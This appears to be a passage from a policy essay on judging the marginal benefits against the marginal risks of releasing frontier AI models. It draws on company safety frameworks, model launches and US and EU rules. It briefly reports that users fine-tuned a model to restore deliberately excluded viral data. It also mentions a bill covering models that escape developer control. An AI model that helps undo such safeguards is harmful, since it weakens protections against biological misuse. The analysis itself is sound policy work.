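That second weakness is a loss for people who work on vaccines and disease surveillance, because a general model of DNA might have helped them identify which mutations could help a virus spread or evade a vaccine. Researchers who protect crops and livestock lost the same help, even though many of the viruses they study don't infect people. So did researchers who use modified human viruses to deliver gene therapy. The case against the exclusion is that it withholds the tool from people who would use it to prevent disease, while the virus sequences remain public.

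How much scientists lost depends on their alternatives. For a well-studied virus such as influenza, they can compare thousands of natural samples, measure the effects of mutations in the laboratory, or train a smaller model on that virus family, so the marginal loss may be small. It could be much larger for a newly emerged virus, which offers few samples and little time for experiments. An assessor should therefore estimate the loss separately for well-studied and newly emerged viruses.

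The exclusion preserved one promising use. Researchers have used Evo 2 and other models to design viruses that infect the bacterium *E. coli*, and such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't. In Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, engineers in vaccine manufacturing and public health security see good reasons to continue this research but ask whether safeguards are developing fast enough.

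Users can also undo the exclusion. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* points out that users of the first Evo model had already restored the missing viral data by fine-tuning. A vaccine laboratory with computing staff could do the same for legitimate work. A novice would find it harder, so the exclusion probably works best against unskilled attackers. It offers little protection against a skilled team, and it hinders small public health laboratories more than large companies.

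Controlled access to data could restore some of the benefit. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would govern certain biological data the way hospitals and researchers already handle sensitive health records. An approved vaccine group could then train a model on data the public could not download. Supporters of such controls generally want biological data to be open by default, with restrictions only on a narrow set of new data that could give AI models dangerous abilities.

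Controlled access hinders vaccine researchers less than leaving the data out altogether, provided the approval process is quick and open to small institutions. But it can't protect data that is already public. It therefore makes the most sense for new laboratory results that would substantially improve a model, and the least for virus sequences that anyone could have copied years ago.

### From claim to decision

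OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents a model built to speed up biology and drug discovery. OpenAI offers it only to eligible organisations, and extended access worldwide in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* lists Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher among the early customers. Should OpenAI release it to everyone instead?

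The assessor could restate the goal as saving hours of skilled work on projects that reach a usable result. The comparator is the best general-purpose model on the market together with open design software, which laboratories would otherwise use. OpenAI has published a list of biological tests for a later version of the model, including laboratory troubleshooting, virology problems and protein binding. Test scores alone don't show how many hours the model saves, or how much it adds to an attacker's abilities.

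Suppose that 1,000 laboratories would qualify for access, that another 2,000 would use the model only if it were released generally, and that an hour of skilled work is worth $100. These figures and the ones below are invented.

| Per year | Qualifying laboratories | Other laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Hours saved by each with GPT-Rosalind | 2,000 | 400 |
| Hours saved by each with the comparator | 1,500 | 300 |
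| Gross benefit | $200 million | $80 million |
| Marginal benefit | $50 million | $20 million |

General release adds only $20 million a year, because vetted access already provides the $50 million of marginal benefit to qualifying laboratories. A company could still advertise general release as worth $280 million a year.

Suppose a deliberate outbreak would cost $1 trillion and vetted access adds almost no risk. The break-even probability for general release is then $20 million divided by $1 trillion, or 0.002% a year. With the gross figure, it would be 0.028%.

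Nobody can measure a probability that small directly. But if the annual chance of such an outbreak with existing AI tools is 0.01%, general release breaks even when it raises that chance by a fifth. The Active Site trial, the largest of its kind, could not rule out an increase of that size, because its pooled estimate ranged from a 26% fall in success to a 162% rise. A trial that could do so would have to be far larger and compare GPT-Rosalind with existing models.

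On these figures, OpenAI should keep access restricted. The possible loss is enormous, the extra benefit is modest, and the evidence can't show that the risk is below the threshold. This conclusion is most likely to change if other laboratories would gain more than the assumed 100 hours each. A small laboratory with no virologist might gain far more from the model than a company like Moderna, which has its own experts. If the extra benefit were $200 million instead of $20 million, general release would break even at a tripling of the risk, and the case for it would be much stronger.

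OpenAI could find out by admitting more small laboratories and measuring how much time they save. Admitting them would also provide some of the missing benefit. If half of the other laboratories qualified, general release would add only $10 million a year, and a 10% increase in the risk would be enough to cancel that out. OpenAI would need to reconsider the decision if someone released an equally capable open model that attackers could use instead.

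## How AI companies treat benefits in release decisions

The GPT-Rosalind example lacked a measure of how much more the model helps laboratories than the tools they already have, which OpenAI is best placed to collect. Whether a company collects such figures depends partly on its safety framework, the document that explains how it tests models for severe risks and how it responds to the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such frameworks and described nine elements that many of them share. The nine include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, but not an assessment of benefits.

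The table compares the rules of four companies. For OpenAI, it relies on the threshold rules that METR quotes.

| Company | Comparator for risk | Comparator for benefit | Can benefit change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI models of 2023, for novel biological and chemical weapons; rivals' models, if it argues from marginal risk | None stated | Yes |
| OpenAI | Tools of 2021, for biological and chemical weapons | None in its threshold rules | Not under its threshold rules |
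| Google | Other public models | None in its rules on accepting risk | Yes, for open weights |
| Meta | Existing tools other than general-purpose AI | Similar models, in an early comparison | Yes, but Meta doesn't explain how |

Anthropic gives benefit the most formal role. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the risks of its models are "justified by corresponding benefits". If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and defends going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its rivals' and describe the benefits, "if any", of keeping its models available or building better ones. If the argument about rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body,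 must approve the report.

A company that wants to subtract the risks of its rivals' models from those of its own model also has to state its model's benefits. But Anthropic doesn't require itself to subtract the benefits that rivals' models already provide, and by the consistency test it should.

Benefits matter more in Anthropic's decisions than they used to. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. A company with a fixed limit on risk can decide without weighing benefits, but if it allows itself to go ahead because the benefits justify the risk, a sound decision depends on good evidence for those benefits.

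OpenAI's rules are closer to a fixed limit. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens by noting that advanced models "create significant benefits and also bring new risks", but its thresholds depend on the risks. According to METR, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. OpenAI then holds the model back until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the highest level, "Critical", for its upcoming model Astra. It acknowledged that such models can also strengthen defences, but based this conclusion on capability tests and expert assessments.

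The limit has an exception. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The comparison is then with the rival's model instead of the tools of 2021, which raises the difficulties that Williams and colleagues identified.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets two conditions for releasing a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability for misuse. First, safeguards must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Google considers other public models when judging this risk, reasoning that if they are just as capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little. Second, Google must protect the model's weights well enough against theft, unless it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights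 outweigh the risks".

Google does not specify what to measure those benefits against. The obvious comparison is with a monitored service running the same model. If Google counted only the risk that the open weights add beyond other public models, but counted everything people would do with the weights as a benefit, it would repeat the mistake that produced the eighteen-to-one ratio in the hospital example.

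METR quotes Microsoft's and Amazon's rules on thresholds. Microsoft gives a model its lowest rating for weapons if the model doesn't respond to relevant questions or repeats information that is already public, so the baseline for comparison is public information. Higher ratings depend on how much "uplift" the model gives experts or less skilled people. Amazon defines its thresholds as capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks" and applies safeguards when a model crosses one. Both companies define these thresholds by danger alone, so the thresholds don't show how the companies weigh benefits in the rest of a release decision.

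Outside reviewers have given companies little reason to measure benefits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, grouped under identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. The scores predate the frameworks' 2026 versions. The median was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. If a company never states the most risk it would accept, outsiders can't tell whether it accepted more because of a promised benefit.

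### Meta's second version

When Meta published its first framework in February 2025, it wrote in *Our Approach to Frontier AI* that the framework "takes into account the benefits of the technology we're developing". Under the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, staff record a model's "anticipated benefits" at the start of the process. At the end, a senior executive approves the model, asks for more tests or demands more safeguards, but the framework's description of that decision mentions only residual risk.

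The rest of the document gives benefits a larger role. Meta makes an unusual commitment that, if a model crosses its threshold for dual-use cyber capabilities, the company will "rigorously study" how much the capability helps attackers and defenders, given their actual motives, money and skills. It will also consider giving defenders, such as major software providers and open-source projects, access that others don't get. Together, these steps come close to comparing marginal benefit with marginal risk across several release options. For biology and chemistry, Meta sees potential benefits in letting trusted researchers use models with fewer safeguards.

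Meta says it considers both benefits and risks when it decides how to develop and release AI, partly to find safeguards that reduce significant risks without "eliminating the benefits we hoped to deliver". So benefits can affect which safeguards Meta chooses and who gets access. They don't appear to excuse a high risk, because a model rated "High" or "Critical" needs safeguards that bring it down to "moderate or lower" before release.

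At the start of a project, Meta compares the new model's expected capabilities, uses and benefits with those of its own and other companies' models. This could be a starting point for measuring how much benefit the new model would add, but Meta doesn't commit to calculating that. It uses the comparison to track performance, anticipate risks and choose tests and safeguards. Meta also promises to publish reports on new models that include test results, safeguards and the reasons for release decisions in each area of risk, but it doesn't promise to report benefits.

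Meta's baselines for risk are also inconsistent. Its framework covers only catastrophes that are "net new", meaning that nobody could cause them in the same way with existing tools, excluding general-purpose AI. But Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Suppose attackers succeed 10% of the time without AI, 25% with existing models and 30% with the new one. The uplift study would show an increase of 5 percentage points, while a comparison without AI would show 20. Both figures are useful, but a company that set its threshold using the baseline without AI and tested its models against existing ones would underestimate how close they were to the threshold.

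The second version of Meta's framework also changed which models count as too dangerous. The first version applied to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which could exclude a model if attackers had another way to do the same thing. The main standard is now whether a model would "substantially contribute", which Meta defines as being a material factor, so it covers more models. However, the consequence for a high-risk model is milder, because Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations".

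### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

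Mythos should therefore be compared with Fable, which its users could have anyway. Suppose the hospitals from the earlier example would find 90 bugs a quarter with Mythos, 86 with Fable and 80 with their scanners. They would find 10 more bugs with Mythos than with their scanners, but only 4 more than with Fable. If the hospitals approved to use Mythos would find 3 of those 4, giving it to everyone would lead to only 1 more being found.

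Anthropic could also measure how much the safeguards hinder honest users by randomly assigning security teams to Fable or Mythos and comparing their results. It could attribute any difference to the safeguards, which is harder in most comparisons between models because many things differ at once. Figures on how many organisations applied for Mythos, how many Anthropic approved and how long they waited would show which honest users the safeguards still hindered.

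The announcement included a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines. The score is evidence of Fable's capability, but it doesn't show the model's marginal benefit. Anthropic's advice to customers is more informative on that point, because it recommends a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, for most coding and knowledge work. This suggests that Fable's marginal benefit is concentrated in a minority of harder tasks, though the advice may reflect price as well as quality.

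Anthropic's policy did not require a new judgement about benefits for this release, because it ties that judgement to periodic Risk Reports, the latest from August. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, the policy requires a new analysis of the risks but not of the benefits.

The Risk Reports also discuss benefits in very general terms. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic spent about four pages on "Benefits from Anthropic's operating as a frontier AI company", including its ability to make safer practices feasible and to inform the world about AI, and less than a page on its overall judgement of risks and benefits. The trading platform Webull later reported that Anthropic considered its models to have passed a "societal cost-benefit test". The benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier may be large, but they can't justify releasing a particular model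 if the company could hold it back and keep most of its influence.

More specific claims appear in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The foreword, by the company's president, Daniela Amodei, includes these three:

| Benefit claimed | Comparison in the foreword | Comparison needed for marginal benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The World Health Organization's Africa office writes its Ebola situation report in under an hour | Up to a full day before | The same staff with another AI model |
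| Claude designed new protein binders | Weeks or months per target for a specialist | A specialist using the same open design tools |
| Defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws | None | Older models and scanners on the same budget |

The first two at least give a starting point, and the time saved on Ebola reports could matter a great deal during an outbreak. The third is a gross count of flaws found and doesn't show how many were fixed. All three concern Claude in general, so none shows what version 5.2 added.

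On 30 November, three weeks after the release, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The same method applies to what customers lose from the pause. They still have Fable 5.2 and its rivals, so they lose the improvement new models would have offered over these for as long as the pause lasts.

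### Inkling and the benefits of openness

Thinking Machines released Inkling as an open-weight model in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that the decision depended mainly on whether the model would add material risk "beyond what existing open-weights models already pose". The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or how easily it can be customised, would make harmful capabilities easier to use. This is sensible, because a model can increase risk without being more capable than competing models.

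The company and four outside organisations tested Inkling and a smaller version. The company also fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous someone could make them. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. OpenAI assessed the added risk of gpt-oss in much the same way.

Thinking Machines argues that open models let many people develop AI, let outsiders inspect choices made in training, and keep expertise from concentrating in a few laboratories, but it offers no supporting measurements. These benefits apply to open models in general, and other open models already existed. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines had used data generated by some of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. By the consistency test, Inkling's benefit is what it adds beyond those existing models.

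Inkling may well offer something that existing models don't. Axios reports that its developer stresses customisation rather than presenting it as the strongest model available. Customisation could give businesses better results at lower cost. A company could test that claim by fine-tuning Inkling and Kimi K2.5 on the same business data with the same budget, then comparing them on the business's own tasks.

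Thinking Machines also weakens its own case for open weights. Its Tinker service lets customers fine-tune a model while the company keeps the weights, monitors use and can revoke access. The company says this kind of service "still captures most of the benefits of openness" at less risk than open weights. The marginal benefit of publishing weights is then whatever the service can't provide, such as the ability to run a model privately or keep it permanently. That may be most of the value for a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company, but it may be small for many other customers.

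Thinking Machines' general rule is to "choose the most open option the evidence supports" at each stage. This requires evidence that greater openness is safe enough, but not that it is better. Under the net-value rule, a developer might offer only a monitored service even when open weights would pass the safety test, because releasing the weights would add more risk than benefit. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its approach is incomplete and plans to publish criteria for moving between stages.

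Thinking Machines' most ambitious idea is to separate dangerous capabilities from general ones. If developers could remove the knowledge needed for a biological weapon and leave the rest of a model intact, they could release the model openly and lose little of its benefit. The company cites early evidence from filtering training data but calls such separation an open research question. A capable model might be able to reconstruct the removed knowledge, and there may be no clear boundary between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge.

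Even successful filtering makes a model worse at the legitimate work most similar to the dangerous kind, as users of Evo 2 discovered. This loss wouldn't show up in an average score on unrelated tasks, so a developer should report separately how a filtered model performs for vaccine researchers, for example. Removing dangerous abilities without losing useful ones will probably be harder in cybersecurity, where finding a flaw depends on the same understanding of code that programmers want from a model.

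### Reasons for not measuring benefit

Meta gives the fullest explanation of why benefits are hard to quantify. Benefits and risks emerge gradually and on different schedules. The value of scientific research is hard to put into numbers, and other discoveries contribute to the same results. Even when a benefit has a dollar value, people disagree about how much it matters to society.

These difficulties are real, but Meta itself compares them with the difficulty of quantifying risk, and it quantifies risk anyway. For example, once a model solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta runs more realistic tests. This percentage is a rough indicator that Meta can measure and act on, not the probability of a disaster. Meta could choose similar indicators for benefit, such as how many additional serious flaws defenders repair in a month with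 the new model compared with the previous one.

The unpredictable uses of a general-purpose model are a better excuse for not assessing its benefits, but no company can foresee every misuse either. Meta admits that it can't anticipate every threat, so it studies a limited number of scenarios. A company could assess benefits the same way, starting with the three or four uses it advertises most prominently. It could then add an allowance for other uses, based on earlier releases.

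Some thresholds are meant to hold however large the benefit. For irreversible catastrophes, this is the best argument for leaving benefits out, but it doesn't cover decisions below the threshold, which include most releases, or the choice between safeguards that would all meet it. The argument is also less convincing when the threshold changes with competitors' behaviour, or when the company reserves the right to go ahead because the benefits are large.

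Asking companies to quantify benefits could backfire, because a company with a strong incentive to release would probably overestimate them, and readers might trust a precise-looking number too much. But Anthropic, Google and Meta already let benefits influence their decisions. A published estimate that named the alternative used for comparison would at least give outsiders a specific claim to dispute.

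In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), considers it a mistake to ask whether AI's benefits are worth its risks as if the risks were fixed. He thinks the question is also how to build AI, because the risks depend on how companies build it and how societies govern it. This is a fair objection to a single verdict on AI as a whole, but it makes measuring marginal benefit more important, because a company deciding how to release a model has to choose between safeguards, groups of users and dates, and each choice changes the benefit as well as the risk.

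## How regulators can test a benefit claim

Companies that consider benefits in their release decisions rarely name the alternative they are comparing with. A regulator could require them to name it, but under current rules for advanced AI, developers must provide a lot of information about risk and almost none about marginal benefit.

### What the rules ask now

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before release, a company that has signed the code decides whether each serious risk is acceptable, using criteria it set in advance and a safety margin. It also sends the EU's AI Office a report justifying the decision. The code allows lighter testing for a model at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. This makes an existing model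 the baseline for risk, but none of these steps requires the company to show what its model adds for users.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Information from a model doesn't count toward that risk if people could find much the same information in a public source other than a general-purpose AI model. An assessor therefore discounts what an attacker could have learned from a textbook, but not from a rival's chatbot, so the baseline doesn't rise with every release. The developer has to list the model's intended uses but doesn't have to show that the model serves them better than existing tools.

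New York nearly went further with its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. American courts often consider how useful an activity is when they decide whether its risks are unreasonable, so judges might have ended up comparing benefits. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

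The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, came closest to treating benefits and risks alike. Its July 2024 report on open-weight models considered the marginal benefits and risks of these models, and compared them with closed models and other technologies. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future, and advised the government to keep collecting evidence. The report was advice to the president and imposed no requirements on developers.

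### What changed between NIST's drafts

The US standards agency, NIST, once advised developers to "weigh potential benefits against the misuse risks" when deciding how much misuse risk they would find unacceptable. This advice appeared in the July 2024 draft of NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). Developers were to compare the risk with other resources available to an attacker, but the draft named nothing to compare the benefits with.

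The January 2025 version, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), omits this instruction. Before release, a developer following this version estimates the residual risk and records why it falls within the organisation's risk tolerance. The main practices mention a model's benefits only as a reason the developer might change that tolerance and then revise its planned safeguards. A company could raise its tolerance because it expects large benefits, without saying how large or compared with what. The treatment of risk became more precise over the same period, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists a clearer "marginal risk" framework among the main improvements.

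The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, praised the January 2025 draft for "more robust guidance" on weighing a model's benefits against its risks, although the clearest passage on the subject was in the previous draft. CDT may have been thinking of a new appendix on chemical and biological misuse, which includes a table of potential benefits and risks for seven kinds of task. For laboratory assistance, for example, the benefits include fewer human errors, and the risk is that dangerous experiments would require less expertise. The table does not estimate the size of any benefit or compare it with an alternative, although the same appendix tells assessors to estimate how much a model increases risk beyond what attackers can already do.

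NIST stopped taking comments in March 2025 and appears not to have published a final version. The guidance would be voluntary in any case.

A regulator could still use many of the draft's methods for measuring risk to measure benefit. In one of the draft's examples, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. The attacker can then carry out 25% more attacks, so the marginal risk is a quarter of the existing harm. The same arithmetic applies to defenders. Suppose one kind of attack costs hospitals $40 million a year, and defenders' current work prevents another $100 million of damage. If the model saves both sides 20% of their time, it adds $10 million of risk and $25 million of benefit a year.

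The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that the effect may not be proportional, because each extra target may be harder to break into than the last or cheaper attacks may attract more attackers. Defenders also have limits, and if hospitals can install only 10% more fixes, the benefit falls to $10 million, which is no more than the added risk.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is poor, the result can depend on who has the burden of proof. In the GPT-Rosalind example, general release added $20 million a year in benefit, but the best trial couldn't rule out a 162% rise in novices' success. If the chance of a $1 trillion outbreak, assumed to be 0.01% a year, rose by the same percentage, the added expected harm would be $162 million a year.

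If the developer has to show that the marginal benefit justifies the risk, it fails, because the $20 million benefit doesn't cover the $162 million risk, and the model stays with approved laboratories. If the government has to show that the release is dangerous, it fails, because the results of the same trial are consistent with no added danger, and the model goes on general release.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer can keep a useful model from people who would never have misused it, which in the example costs them up to $20 million a year. But putting it on the government can allow a release that does far more harm than good. That loss could be larger, which is a good reason to put the burden on the developer here. By the same reasoning, the government should bear the burden for a model that writes advertisements, since misuse would do limited damage.

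The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a model. The developer has the model, the usage records and usually the money to run a trial. If the government has to prove danger, the developer gains little by looking for it, and officials have no evidence to take to court if nobody has tested the model. If the developer has to prove a benefit, it will test for one, although it will be tempted to choose a test that its model is sure to pass.

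### The bills in Congress

Anthropic has proposed that the government meet a heavy burden before blocking a model. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

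Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model. The department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything outside evaluators had said. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

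This last requirement is a kind of benefit test, since users lose the benefit they would have had from a model when a court blocks it. But the requirement, as Hashim quotes it, includes no comparison with existing alternatives, so a judge who heard the developer describe everything its model can do might easily count the full benefit, including what users could get elsewhere. The developer's own losses would count too.

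Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the court would have no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The department would already have proved an imminent catastrophe, but a danger to 60 people and a danger to 60 million both pass that threshold. A judge weighing the danger against the losses from a block needs to know how many people are at risk.

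The word "imminent" may be the biggest obstacle. If a release raised the annual chance of a $1 trillion outbreak by 0.1 percentage points, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year, but few judges would call the outbreak imminent. By the time it was imminent, it would be too late to block the release of open weights.

Still, a good reason to make officials go to court is that a government that can block models on its own authority can use that power against a company it dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the bill partly to protect itself from this. But if the burden of proof were on the developer, a court could give the same protection by checking that officials had assessed the developer's evidence fairly.

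The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it takes up part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the duties, which vary with the size of the developer: descriptions of each model, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. None of these duties requires developers to show a benefit. Both proposals would override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so whichever passed could settle for years whether American developers have to give any evidence of benefit.

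Neither has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Anthropic's text was still a discussion draft when it leaked, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that the company would change it. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends.

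### The case against a benefit test

Many people would oppose any rule that made developers prove a benefit, and some of their reasons are strong.

Officials are bad at predicting innovation. Someone estimating the benefits of the web in 1990 would have missed most of them, and a regulator who had to approve each new use would have delayed many of them. Developers and outside experts also predict badly, as METR's first trial showed. A regulator could avoid most forecasting by asking for measurements of the benefits of the uses that the developer advertises and adding an allowance for other uses.

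A benefit test could also protect large companies from competition, because a trial costs about the same whether the developer has fifty employees or five thousand. Measuring benefit against existing models makes this worse. A newcomer whose model merely equals the market leader's would show no marginal benefit and might never get to sell it, even at half the price. Regulators can address part of the problem by counting lower prices and wider access as benefits. The consistency test addresses the rest, since a model that does no more than existing ones, and is available on the same terms, probably adds little risk either and so needs little benefit to justify it. Regulators could let such a model through after an inexpensive comparison. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends this kind of comparison for assessing risk, particularly to developers with few resources, who can compare their model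 with a widely used one whose dangers other people have already studied.

A harder objection comes from ordinary law, which doesn't require anyone to prove that a new kitchen knife is useful or cuts better than existing ones. Buyers decide that for themselves, and the police deal with the few who misuse it. This works when buyers bear most of the risk and any single misuse does limited damage. It works much less well for a capability that could help someone start an epidemic, because the people in danger didn't choose to buy it. Regulators of medicines, chemicals and pathogen research already ask about alternatives for similar reasons.

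These objections are good reasons to keep the test narrow. A regulator could apply it only to a model with a severe-risk capability, and only if the developer relies on benefits to justify the risk that remains after safeguards. A developer that can show its release adds no material risk would not have to prove any benefit. For models that do face the test, the burden of proof could depend on whether the developer can reverse the release. The government would have to show that a monitored service is dangerous if the developer can shut it down, while a developer releasing open weights would have to show what they add beyond the monitored service. In either case, no benefit would justify a risk above an absolute limit.

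Even a narrow test takes time, and while officials read the evidence, hospitals may go without a tool that would have protected them. A fixed deadline would help, as would letting vetted defenders use the model during the review. Their results would also be some of the best evidence available.

### Who checks the evidence

CDT asked NIST to encourage developers to consult independent experts, who, unlike employees, have no strong interest in the outcome. It wanted these experts to include social scientists, because a model's danger depends on how people behave as well as on what the model can do. The same is true of a model's benefit. For example, a specialist in breaking into networks can judge whether a model finds real flaws, but a hospital technician knows better whether anyone will have time to fix them.

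An evaluator's independence depends a great deal on who pays. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the results, and would let evaluators certify themselves, without the standards or licences that the FRONTIER Act would require. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A rule against paying for a particular result wouldn't stop that, because evaluators who want to be hired again have reason to be easy to work with. The regulator could instead choose the evaluator and pay from a fund that all large developers contribute to.

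Evidence about benefits should also be easier to publish than evidence about risks. A detailed account of how a model might help someone make a weapon could be dangerous, but figures on how many software bugs hospitals fixed usually aren't. A developer may have commercial reasons to keep such figures private, but it can rarely cite security as a reason.

### A reviewer's checklist

Before checking a benefit claim, a reviewer should ask the developer to state it in one sentence that names the comparator, the users, the form of release, the outcome and a date. In the hospital example, the sentence might be: "By next June, open weights will help hospitals find six more critical bugs a quarter than they would with today's scanners plus restricted access for vetted teams." A developer that can't write such a sentence hasn't yet made a testable claim.

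| Error | Visible sign | Evidence to request | When to look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak comparator | The developer compares its model with no tool, an outdated model or a scanner on default settings | Results for the best alternative that users could realistically have, on the same tasks and budget | After six months, or when a strong rival appears |
| Gross benefit | The developer gives a total, such as 90 bugs found, and subtracts nothing | The comparator's total, with both followed through to bugs fixed and attacks prevented | After the first three months of use |
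| Different baselines for benefit and risk | The developer measures risk against existing models but benefit against nothing | Both estimates against the same alternative on the same date, with a reason for any gap between them | Whenever either estimate changes |
| Benefit available through narrower access | The developer defends open release with uses that approved or monitored users could carry out | Results under restricted access, with the numbers of applicants and refusals and the waiting times | Before each widening of access |
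| Developer-only evidence | The developer chose the tests, ran them and published a summary | Test plans written before the results, the full scores, and a repeat by an evaluator the developer did not choose | After each major update |
| No later check | The claim has no deadline, and nobody is responsible for reporting on it | A target, a date, a named person, and a comparison of the developer's earlier forecasts with what happened | On a date fixed at approval, no more than a year away |

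Some of this evidence won't exist when the reviewer asks for it. In the hospital example, today's scanners find 60 bugs and open release would raise the total to 90. The developer might not know whether vetted teams with restricted access would find 60% or 80% of the other 30, so the marginal benefit of open weights over restricted access could be 12 bugs or 6. The reviewer can credit the developer with 6 until it produces better evidence, which is less drastic than rejecting the claim and gives the developer a reason to run the test.

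The comparator gets a six-month review because open models have been catching up quickly with closed ones. If the marginal benefit or risk has changed by then, the regulator can relax or tighten the conditions on a monitored service. It can't tighten them for weights that have already been released, so the most useful time to review an open release is beforehand, after a few months of restricted access have shown what approved users can do with the model and who still can't get access.
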